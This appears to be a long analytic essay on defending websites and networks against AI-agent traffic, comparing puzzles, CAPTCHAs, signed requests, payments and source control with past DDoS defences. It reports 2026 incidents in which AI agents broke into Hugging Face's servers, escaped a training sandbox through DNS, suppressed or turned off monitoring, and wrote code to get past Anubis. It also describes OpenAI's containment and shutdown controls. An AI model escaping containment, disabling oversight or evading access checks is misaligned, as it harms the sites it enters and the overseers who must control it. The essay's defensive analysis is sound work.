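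The 19 minutes may be an underestimate. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, but Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on the 24th. If both dates are right, the attackers were inside for about three days before anyone noticed. The 28 hours of response are not typical of a large company, because DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person.

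Hugging Face, which has paid staff and used AI to sort its alerts, was not clearly faster. It locked the agents out on Monday 13 July, at least 32 hours after one of them first ran commands on its servers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

The security company Elastic argues that its existing detection rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents mostly moved between servers in familiar ways. But matching rules to an attack is easy once the victim has published the details, and the match does not show how many false alarms the rules would raise on an ordinary day.

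False alarms are a bigger problem here than in a flood, because intruders' actions are rare. Suppose a company records a million events a day, 100 of them an intruder's, and its monitor is right 99 per cent of the time. The monitor raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the company acts only when two independent monitors both flag an event, it gets 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones, few enough for people to check. Real monitors are seldom fully independent, but Hugging Face found its intruders by combining alerts in this way.

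Even with the second monitor, half of the alarms are false, so letting software act on all of them would often disrupt legitimate work. If a flood filter blocks a customer by mistake, the customer can reload the page. Automatic defence against an intruder may mean shutting down a server or cancelling an employee's login, so the company could cause its own denial of service. A sensible compromise is to automate steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending an account for ten minutes, and to decide beforehand who may order the rest.

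Waiting for a person to respond also gives an AI agent time to act. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. At that rate, an agent could issue 475 commands in DIVD's 19 minutes of detection and about 42,000 in the 28 hours that followed. It would send only one command every 2.4 seconds, so it would not trigger a rate limit of one request a second.

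The attackers had full control of DIVD's helpdesk server within seconds, too quickly for any of these alarms to have helped. According to DIVD, they got no further partly because it had already divided its network into separate segments, a precaution that did not depend on anyone reacting in time.

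## Making requesters pay or identify themselves

A website that cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones can require everyone to do some computation, pay money or prove their identity before it responds. A small requirement hardly affects someone who wants one page, but it adds up for someone who wants a million. Like SYN cookies, such requirements do not help when a flood fills the link to the server, but they can work against AI agents, which mostly send complete requests.

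### Puzzles that cost the sender time

In 1992, the cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders perform a complex computation for each message, to show that they thought the message worth receiving. The work would hardly burden ordinary people, whose computers have time to spare, but a spammer sending millions of messages would run out of processor time. Engineers call such schemes proof of work.

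Most proof-of-work puzzles use a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the number to the text, so a computer has to try about 65,000 texts on average to find one whose hash begins with 16 zero bits. The recipient can check the answer by computing a single hash.

Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, adapted the idea to defend against denial-of-service attacks like the one on Panix. They compare the server to a restaurant with 40 tables, which a saboteur disables by booking them all. In response, the restaurant makes each caller solve an hour-long puzzle to book a table, and it accepts bookings at most a day ahead. A real guest needs to solve only one puzzle, while a saboteur working around the clock can solve 24, which leaves 16 tables free. But two saboteurs could still fill the restaurant, so a puzzle that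 stops one attacking machine may not stop a botnet.

To make a puzzle, the server hashes a secret together with the time and the client's request, then hashes the result again. It gives the client the second hash and most of the first, and the client finds the missing bits by trial and error. Each extra missing bit doubles the work. As with SYN cookies, the server does not need to store anything for each puzzle, because the client returns the time and the request with its solution. The server can skip the puzzles when it is not under attack and make them harder as an attack gets worse.

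### A price that stops abusers also stops honest users

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. A spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run, and advertisers had at times paid 0.1 cents per message. To make spam unprofitable at that price, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per message, limiting each computer to 2,000 messages a day. The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so this limit seems generous.

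However, spammers could also use hijacked computers, which cost them nothing. If they controlled a million, reducing spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would require a puzzle that limited each computer to 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes of computing per message.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. After allowing for fast and slow computers, the limits would have left 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of customers unable to send all their legitimate mail. Applied hourly, they would have affected 5 to 13 per cent, because many people switch on their computers and send several messages at once. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme could work only with exceptions for trusted senders, which would make it complicated and fragile.

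Their objection applies even more strongly to AI agents. Suppose a website requires a puzzle that takes one second of processor time for each request, and a processor costs 4 cents an hour. A million requests would take 278 processor-hours and cost about $11. The agent in an earlier example spent one cent on tokens to decide on each request, or $10,000 for a million. The puzzle would raise its costs by only about 0.1 per cent. To double them, each puzzle would have to take 15 minutes, and someone reading the site on a phone would wait at least that long for a page.

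A botnet operator does not even pay the $11. If 300,000 hijacked devices can each solve one puzzle a second, together they can still send 300,000 requests a second.

### Anubis, two years on

Anubis, which Xe Iaso released in January 2025, gives each visitor's browser a puzzle of this kind. By July 2025, people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, and its users included UNESCO, GNOME and the video software project FFmpeg, according to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. At the default setting, a browser needs about 65,000 tries to solve the puzzle and gets a pass valid for a week.

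In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated how much computing time this takes a crawler. He assumed that 11,508 websites used the program, one for each person who had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. A computer from a cloud company's free tier could earn passes to all of them, each valid for a week, in about six minutes.

This assumes that crawlers keep their passes, which many may not do, but the result hardly changes if they solve a new puzzle for every page. At the speed Ormandy measured, solving one for each of the 2 million requests a day that get past Anubis at git.kernel.org would take about 17 hours of processor time, which costs about 70 cents at 4 cents an hour.

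Anubis does stop many crawlers, but probably more by filtering out simple software than by making each request take more computation. A simple crawler downloads pages without running the code in them, so it never attempts the puzzle. Anubis therefore loses its effect when crawler operators switch to software that runs the code. Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, a notice shown to visitors, describes Anubis as a "good enough" placeholder until its developers get better at recognising headless browsers.

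In the summer of 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg warned that crawlers were solving Anubis's puzzles (shared by moelf on the forum Hacker News as *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*). Only 3 per cent of requests passed at GNOME in March 2025, compared with about a third of requests for commit pages at git.kernel.org in 2026. The two sites may attract different crawlers, so these figures do not measure how fast Anubis is becoming less effective. Anubis still helps git.kernel.org, where the requests it stops would otherwise keep about 32 more processor cores busy.

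AI agents can also get past Anubis. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, describes asking an AI assistant to read a discussion on a Linux mailing list. Anubis blocked the assistant, which then wrote a program that got past the puzzle. Zakaria was a programmer preparing a contribution to Linux, so Anubis had blocked a legitimate user.

People with slow devices bear much of the burden. An anonymous commenter, semiquaver, reported in 2026 that FFmpeg's mailing-list site had made its puzzle 256 times as hard as the default, and that an iPhone 17 took about 180 seconds to solve it. The figure is plausible, since the puzzle takes about 17 million tries and the phone made about 100,000 a second. LibreNews reports that long waits at GNOME occurred when many people opened the same link from a chat room or a news site. Anubis treated the surge in traffic like an attack and gave these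 visitors harder puzzles.

Anubis also requires JavaScript, which text-only browsers and news-feed readers do not run. Most screen readers for blind people work with an ordinary browser, although Zakaria lists them among the programs that do not run JavaScript. He estimates that people solving 10 million two-second puzzles a day would together spend about 230 years waiting every year, but nobody knows how many puzzles people actually solve.

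A puzzle that depends on memory instead of processor speed would be fairer to people with old phones. Laurie and Clayton mention a design in which the slowest machines took only four times as long as the fastest, and Anubis's developers have been working on a puzzle of this type. Even with such a puzzle, a second of a rented computer's time would cost very little.

### Reasoning gates

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, tried to design a puzzle that takes a lot of computation for AI agents in particular. Their "reasoning gate" is a word puzzle that an agent must solve before it can use a website. The agents they consider all run on language models, which use more tokens when they have to reason.

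Each puzzle has a hidden word, spelled by the first letters of the answers to its clues. In one easy example, the clues describe the ancient epic about Troy (Iliad), the layering of social classes (stratification), a straight path in geometry (line), a research method in anthropology (ethnography) and the study of human society (sociology), so the hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have longer hidden words and cover more subjects.

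Kumar and colleagues wanted puzzles that a website can produce in huge numbers and check instantly, that have no cheap shortcut, and that agents limited to text can attempt. They rejected hash puzzles because attackers with graphics chips or botnets can solve them cheaply. They rejected programming tasks because checking an answer means running a stranger's code. Their own method has three steps:

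1. A language model writes sample puzzles, and models of different ability try to solve them. A puzzle counts as hard if only the strongest models succeed. If the difficulty is wrong, the first model writes an easier or harder one.
2. With these samples as a guide, a model writes a large stock of puzzles from randomly chosen words and subjects. Another check removes those with no solution.
3. When an agent asks for access, the website picks puzzles from the stock and compares the agent's answers with the stored ones. The agent gets in if it solves enough of them.

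Solving a gate took up to 9.2 times as many tokens as generating it. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to generate a gate, and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve it. R1 used the most tokens of the reasoning models tested, which also included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio averaged 6.4 for these models and 5.2 for models that answer without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3. An attacker would choose the cheapest model that works, so the averages are more informative than the maximum, but even they may be too high.

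These gates cost agents far more than hash puzzles do. At $5 per million tokens, the 46,000 tokens needed to pass one gate cost 23 cents, so a million passes would cost $230,000, compared with $11 for hash puzzles. But the website also has to pay to generate the gates. At the same price, the 4,900 tokens o3-mini uses to generate one cost about 2.5 cents, so a site that issued 100,000 gates a day would pay $2,450 a day. Few volunteer projects could afford that. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generation costs more than they would like, and they expect large companies to supply gates to smaller sites.

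Their figures also suggest that an attacker could use fewer tokens by choosing a weaker model and retrying when it fails. On gates of mixed difficulty, o3 solved 61 per cent with about 4,500 tokens per attempt, or about 7,400 per success. GPT-4o solved only 37 per cent, but it used about 400 tokens per attempt, or about 1,100 per success. Each failure might also use up a gate the website had paid for. The site could issue only the hardest gates, but legitimate users with cheaper agents would then be unable to get in. GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none of the hardest samples, and o3 solved only 30 per cent.

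Kumar and colleagues also tested the gates on ten people, who had no help from AI. Two of ten attempts succeeded without internet access and six of ten with it, after about 11 minutes on average. Agents running on o3-mini and o3 succeeded every time, taking two and a half to five minutes through a web page and 17 to 30 seconds through a direct software connection. Kumar and colleagues count the human failures as a strength, because attackers cannot hire cheap workers to solve the gates. But the site then needs another way to let people in, and they suggest logins or certified devices. A site that can reliably recognise people that way has less need for the gates.

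Since all of these models date from 2024 and 2025, the exact costs are out of date. If newer models cut the price of solving a gate by 90 per cent, it would fall from 23 cents to 2.3 cents. Generating a gate also gets cheaper, so the ratio between the two costs may stay the same, but attackers are deterred by the price of solving. To restore that price, the website would have to make its gates harder, which would again exclude people with older or cheaper agents.

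Attackers can also prepare their models for the gates. When Kumar and colleagues showed models many solved examples, the models' success rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Extra training gave mixed results. The researchers did not test attackers with large budgets. They also acknowledge that the gates use energy on both sides and that nobody knows how the delays would affect users at scale.

### Why a CAPTCHA no longer proves that someone is human

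A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that show traffic lights. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which specialised programs solved one widely used version, reCAPTCHA v2, more than 83 per cent of the time. General-purpose AI models can now solve types of CAPTCHA they were not trained on, and attackers can also pay people to solve them.

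hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they still slow attackers down and raise their costs. This may be true even if software passes every time, but then a CAPTCHA is just another puzzle and does not prove that a person is present. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a test that adds optical illusions, which AI models at the time struggled with. Earlier CAPTCHAs also relied on things that software could not yet do, so this advantage may not last.

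### Signed requests

A website can ask an agent to prove whose it is instead of looking for signs of a machine. The names that crawlers and agents give are weak evidence of who runs them. *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DataDome found 16.4 million requests in January and February 2026 that falsely claimed to come from Meta's main AI crawler. Another 7.9 million falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT.

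These numbers are large, but they are a small share of the requests made under each name. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 per cent. The figures include only the false claims that DataDome detected, and they leave out agents that pretend to be people using a browser. Still, if a website admits every request that carries a trusted name, attackers can easily get in by using one.

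Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature:

1. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign details such as the address of the website and an expiry time.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made it.

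A copied signature cannot be used on another website, and it soon expires. Signatures let a website set separate limits for each company and know whom to contact when something goes wrong. The moderator of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents gathered had no such information for weeks.

A signature proves who sent a request, but not that the request is harmless. It also works only for companies that want to be recognised. A crawler disguised as a human visitor can leave the signature out, and a website cannot refuse every unsigned request without turning away real people.

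*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests a universal identity system for agents, similar to IP addresses. Every machine in a botnet already has an IP address, yet the botnet's operator usually remains hidden, so an agent's identity would need to lead to a person or company that is accountable for the agent.

### Digital identity for people

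Digital credentials could close part of this gap by letting people prove that they are real people. A government or bank would check someone's identity once and issue a credential, which that person's phone or agent could show to websites. The credential need not reveal a name. It could give each website a different code for the same person, so that websites could not combine their records.

Requiring requesters to identify themselves mainly helps by making a per-account limit harder to evade. With a limit of 100 searches an hour, someone who runs 5,000 agents gets 100 searches an hour in total instead of 500,000. The limit still does not help when the agents belong to 5,000 different people.

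Requiring digital identity also has drawbacks. People without identity documents or a suitable phone could lose access to ordinary websites, and some people would rent out their credentials. A badly designed system could let the issuer see which sites each person visits.

### Payment per request

Websites have traditionally let search engines crawl their pages in exchange for visitors. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), in mid-2025 Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a website. The figure was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. In July 2025, Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default. Website owners can charge crawlers through a pay-per-crawl scheme, in which the site answers a crawler's request with a price and provides the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

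A payment does more good than a puzzle because the site receives the money, whereas processor time spent on a puzzle is wasted. The site's owner can also set a price high enough to matter to the crawler's operator. At a tenth of a cent per page, fetching all 1.48 million commit pages of the main Linux repository would cost $1,480. Downloading the whole history at once would still be free, so an operator who hadn't written software to do that would have a good reason to write it.

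However, a crawler has to identify itself before anyone can charge it, so one that passes as a human visitor pays nothing. Payment therefore works best with companies that already sign their requests, and these are often the easiest to negotiate with anyway.

Small payments may be more practical for AI agents than they were for people. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out that deciding whether a page is worth a fraction of a cent takes a person more effort than the money is worth. An agent could make that decision for its user. It would need a firm spending limit, because a dishonest website could otherwise split one answer across a hundred paid pages, which would be a new form of denial of wallet.

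A flat fee is harder on poor people. At a tenth of a cent per page, someone who reads 100 pages a day would pay about $36 a year, which is trivial for some people but enough to make others stop reading. Government fees for public services have the same drawback. Puzzles are also regressive, since people with old phones wait longest.

Protecting poorer users from fees usually requires some form of identification. If the first 3,000 pages a month were free, for example, that reader would pay almost nothing, while a crawler would use up its allowance after 0.2 per cent of the Linux commits. But the crawler's operator could open 500 accounts and pay nothing either, unless the website could tell that they all belonged to one operator.

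### Should websites have to let agents in?

Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, argue that people who may use a website should normally be able to send an agent. They see the agent as a tool like a browser, and think website operators should not normally care which one a visitor uses. In return, agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them. Websites should also disclose which agents they block. When a website allows anonymous visitors, the agent could prove that it has a user's permission without naming the user.

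They would allow restrictions in proportion to a concrete risk. A restriction must serve its purpose, be no stricter than necessary, and do more good than harm. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy are acceptable reasons, but protecting a company from competition is not. They would let websites block crawlers that collect training data. According to one estimate they cite, these crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents working for users.

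One objection is that websites can forbid customers from sharing accounts with other people, so they should be able to forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account might otherwise have become a paying customer, whereas an agent would not. This reply works for subscriptions but less well for sites that depend on advertising, because an agent can replace a human visit that would have earned revenue. Pattison and colleagues answer that ad blockers are legal. But a site that survives when some visitors block its ads may not survive if most of them send agents.

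A requirement to show harm is also hard to apply to overload. In 2000, a US court stopped a company whose crawler made up about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic. One crawler like this would hardly slow a server down, but 70 would roughly double its traffic. If a website has to wait until the harm is obvious, it may already be offline. Pattison and colleagues avoid part of this problem by accepting evidence about a whole class of agents, including tests done in advance. A volunteer who runs a small site probably cannot produce such evidence, though a large platform can, so the rules would be fairer if small sites had less to prove.

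Many platforms take the opposite view, that they own their systems and may decide who uses them. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service, and X's head of product has threatened to ban users who try it. Pattison and colleagues see US courts moving towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the website, based on Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents. In March 2026, a court temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents to continue.

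The case for keeping agents out is stronger in places that exist for people to deal with each other. Members of a support group for bereaved parents may want to know that everyone who replies is human, even if the agents are polite and the server has plenty of capacity. Pattison and colleagues accept this reason but treat it as an exception that the site has to justify. Arguably, though, people should not have to justify wanting to talk only to each other. This seems right for a support group, because an agent's user loses little if the agent is kept out, while the other members lose what they came for if it is let in. The argument is much less convincing for a shop or a benefits office, where keeping out agents can mean keeping out people who need help with the forms.

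Such a ban is easiest to enforce against agents that say they are AIs. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed it and banned it after it identified itself as an AI. An agent that claimed to be human might have kept editing for longer, so banning every agent that identifies itself gives developers a reason to hide that their agents are AIs.

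## Stopping harmful traffic at its source

Source control means stopping harmful traffic where it originates. Puzzles, fees and identity checks instead leave the work to the website that receives the traffic. Source control often takes much less work, because an internet provider can disconnect a hijacked camera with one command, while a victim may have to filter the traffic from 300,000 of them. But the attack usually hurts someone else's customers, so the provider has little reason to act.

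AI developers can stop their own agents more easily than internet providers can stop a botnet, and they risk lawsuits if they fail. But outsiders revealed most of the main incidents of 2026.

### The rule against forged addresses

Reflection attacks depend on forged return addresses, which the attacker's own internet provider could block. The provider knows which addresses its customers have, so it can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different return address. Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie recommended this check in *Network Ingress Filtering* (2000), also known as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38). The check affects very little legitimate traffic, mainly from customers with two providers who send packets through one using an address from the other.

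However, most of the benefit goes to other networks. Suppose the check costs a network $5,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of damage, spread evenly over 1,000 networks. The network that pays for the check avoids only $50 of damage itself. If all 1,000 networks ran the check, each would pay $5,000 and avoid $50,000 of damage, but no network can bring that about alone.

Luckie and colleagues measured compliance in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), using data from the Spoofer project at CAIDA, an internet research centre. Volunteers run a program that tries to send packets with forged addresses. In the year to August 2019, 19 years after the recommendation, at least a quarter of the tested networks let such packets leave. The volunteers' networks are not a random sample, and compliance may have changed since.

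At least two-thirds of the tested networks also accepted packets from outside that had internal source addresses, even though blocking those packets would have protected the networks themselves. Incentives therefore do not fully explain why operators neglect filtering. Some probably lack the time or worry about breaking something that works. Contacting them helped only a little. Luckie and colleagues confirmed repairs in 352 blocks of addresses and found roughly ten times as many unrepaired blocks.

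If three-quarters of networks followed BCP 38, they would prevent fewer than three-quarters of attacks that use forged addresses, because an attacker can rent a server on one of the remaining networks. BCP 38 also doesn't stop floods that botnets send from their real addresses.

### Repairing the time servers in 2014

Stopping harmful traffic at its source worked much better against NTP amplification. *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla* (Czyz et al., 2014) tracked the number of time servers that still answered the monlist command. That number fell by over 90 per cent, from about 1.4 million in January 2014 to little more than 100,000 in April.

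Owners could easily repair a faulty server by installing a newer version of the software or changing one setting. Engineers scanned the internet for these servers and told the people responsible. The attacks also harmed many of the owners. In *Technical Details Behind a 400Gbps NTP Amplification DDoS Attack* (2014), Matthew Prince of Cloudflare described a flood of 400 gigabits a second from 4,529 time servers. Each server sent about 88 megabits a second on average, enough to slow down a small organisation's connection.

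The attacker's provider would have seen far less traffic. All the queries together took about 720 megabits a second, assuming the amplification factor of 557 that CISA gives for NTP, and Prince thought a single server could have sent them. That provider could have stopped the whole attack with one filter, but it had the least reason to look for an attack because it carried so little of the traffic.

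The repair lasted because new versions of the software no longer answered the command. But about 100,000 vulnerable servers remained, more than 20 times as many as were used in the 400-gigabit flood Prince described. Attackers also moved on to other protocols. In February 2018, they used memcached servers to hit the code-hosting site GitHub with 1.35 terabits a second, over three times the size of the 400-gigabit flood.

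### Police action against booters and botnets

Many attackers have no botnet of their own and instead pay a booter, a website that sells DDoS attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared police actions with five years of attack records, mostly from decoy servers set up to look open to misuse. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied a later international operation.

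| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter market, 2016 | Significant fall | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes booter sites and arrests operators, December 2018 | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| International operation, first wave, December 2022 | Down by 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| Same operation, second wave, 2023 | Minimal | – |

Closing one booter had only a brief effect, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave of the international operation returned under new addresses, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave came back. The new sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the originals, so the seizures did damage individual businesses. Overall booter activity still recovered, presumably because customers went to competitors.

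Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper measure aimed at the customers. From late 2017 to mid-2018, it bought search advertisements that told people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that the number of attacks in Britain stopped growing during the campaign, while the number in the United States continued to rise. Other differences between the two countries may have contributed, but many booter customers were teenagers, and a warning might well have deterred them.

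The most recent case is harder to interpret. Attacks above 1 terabit a second became rarer in the third quarter of 2026, and Cloudflare suggests this was because police acted in March against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%*, 2026).

But Cloudflare's counts imply only 130 such attacks in the first quarter. The number rose sixfold, to 805, in the three months after the police acted. It fell to 251 in the third quarter, still almost twice the first-quarter count. The police may have prevented an even larger rise, or the effect may have been slow because the devices stayed infected, but the later fall doesn't show that the takedowns worked. In the same period, the total number of attacks grew from 10.0 million a quarter to 18.2 million, which The Hacker News connects with booters. Cloudflare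 has also already seen new botnets.

### When a developer runs its own agents

A company that tests its own agents controls the source of their traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now controls its models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed summary in Japanese.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. It places several barriers around them, and groups of its strongest models regularly try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. OpenAI also monitors everything these models write. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

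OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system halts models on the shared computers that run them, so it works even if researchers haven't written a stop button into their own programs. If the central system fails, the models stop too. Such a system matters at OpenAI's scale, since one of its research projects used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

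How fast the switch works matters less than how fast someone decides to use it. On 20 September, before OpenAI completed these changes, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in how its environment handled DNS queries and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Yet the agent ran for about two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

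A halt in 35 seconds would have saved very little of that time without a faster decision. A CrowdStrike executive gave a rate of 1,500 commands an hour for AI intruders. At that rate, an automatic halt after 15 minutes would limit an agent to about 390 commands instead of 3,750. That would be a large improvement, but 390 commands may be plenty for an agent that has already found a password.

Because of its mistakes, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an earlier two-week pause in August. An internet provider that lets forged packets through rarely has to interrupt its business.

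Isolation also ends well before the public gets a model. OpenAI's employees first use it for ordinary work, where it has access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies much more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Unlike a hijacked camera, which cannot stop its internet provider from disconnecting it, an agent with access to its developer's systems might be able to interfere with its own shutdown, so the shutdown control has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

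### Telling the people affected

OpenAI has also been searching its records for other organisations that its agents affected. It had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four of them are Australian government bodies.

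The number does not measure how serious the incidents were. OpenAI said that in some cases its models had "used internet access in unintended ways", which could mean anything from unwanted posts to a break-in. According to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), the company still regards the attack on Hugging Face as the worst case it has found. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes. OpenAI has said the review could take months, so the number may well rise.

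A late notice is nearly useless after a flood of traffic, but it can still be useful after an intrusion. If an organisation learns in September that an agent copied a password in June, it can prevent harm by changing the password, as long as nobody has misused it yet.

### Customers' agents

The developer can still stop agents once customers are running them, but has more trouble deciding which ones to stop. A mistaken halt that would only waste some computer time on a research job harms an innocent person when a customer's agent is halfway through a bank transfer or a hotel booking. Customers may also have good reasons for actions that look bad, such as testing their own websites for flaws.

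OpenAI's control system covers its research computers. For released models, 日本時事新聞 describes different safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and investigations that look for misuse across several accounts. These are designed mainly to catch people who want to do harm, so they would not catch 5,000 customers who each ask for the same exchange rate.

A developer does have one advantage over the website. If its agents work through its own servers, it can see how many of them are about to visit the same site, and it could limit the total. The server in the earlier example can handle 100 requests a second and gets 50 from ordinary users. If the developer limited its agents to a combined 10 requests a second, the mean time per request would be 1/(100 − 60), or 0.025 seconds, and nobody would notice the agents.

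If five developers each limit their agents to 10 requests a second, the agents together send 50 and overload the server again. To prevent this, the developers would have to share their request counts, or the website would have to publish a limit for all agents combined. A developer would also need an estimate of each site's capacity, which outsiders usually cannot see.

### Openly released models

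Open-weight models resemble the unpatched cameras and routers in a botnet. Once people have copies of a model, its developers cannot fix those copies, shut them down remotely, or see what they do. People can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

The comparison with infected devices understates how hard it is to correct open models. The owner of an infected camera doesn't want it to attack anyone and would probably accept an effortless repair, but someone who removed a model's safeguards on purpose would refuse one. Devices also eventually break, while a model file can be copied indefinitely. Most users will move to better models, but the old ones will remain available to anyone who finds them good enough.

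The comparison is also too pessimistic about control at the source. The largest open models need servers with several expensive chips, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can suspend an account much as an internet provider can disconnect an infected camera. But hosts have the same problem as networks under BCP 38. If most of them check their customers carefully, an attacker can go to one that does not, and the careful hosts lose business. Suspending accounts also becomes less effective as smaller models improve and more of them run on ordinary computers.

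Restricting open models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to use one to investigate the attack on its servers, because the commercial models it tried first refused to help. If a rule had kept open models away from hacking tools, the company would have had to use slower methods in the middle of an intrusion. Control at the source therefore works best for agents that a developer runs itself, somewhat less well for its customers' agents, and poorly for models that anyone can download. OpenAI's 35-second switch does not show that agents in general are easy to turn off.

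### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

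Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added.

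No court has ruled on these claims, and a complaint presents only one side. Pusateri's reply has some force, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered other organisations' systems during tests. But it does not address the accusation that OpenAI overlooked warnings. Axios had already reported that staff traced agents scanning the research network in June and let the test continue.

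The complaint also addresses the incentive problem, arguing that governments, businesses and internet users should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. A flooded website could make the same argument against a provider that ignores BCP 38, although the provider usually faces no lawsuit. In the example with 1,000 networks, a provider that had to pay for the $50,000 of damage it could have prevented would spend $5,000 on a filter. Liability could have the same effect on an AI developer, as long as the victim can prove whose agents did the damage.

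### Why outsiders reported the incidents

Developers should have stronger incentives than botnet operators to prevent harm. OpenAI is easy to find and has a lot of money and customers to lose, while a botnet operator hides and mainly risks arrest. Yet Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, independent researchers published the messages on the German wiki, and others found the attempts on American and Canadian government websites.

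The failures in these cases differ. With Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but in the timeline Willison published, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised the alarm on 19 July. By either account, Hugging Face had locked the agents out days before OpenAI found out. With the wiki, computers with OpenAI addresses visited the site in June, so someone at the company probably knew, but OpenAI said nothing in public until September.

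Liability gives a company a reason to monitor its agents, because preventing an attack is cheaper than paying for one. It can also discourage the company from disclosing problems it finds. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one about agents that turned off monitoring. He would have had less to quote from a rival that found the same problem but didn't disclose it.

Aviation's partial answer is to let American pilots avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to a confidential programme. This gives investigators information they would otherwise never get. A similar rule for AI developers would have to exclude recklessness and repeated failures, or a company could escape responsibility just by reporting each failure. It should also still let victims claim for their losses. Penalties would then fall hardest on concealment, which Bonta also alleges,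 accusing OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with material it had already published.

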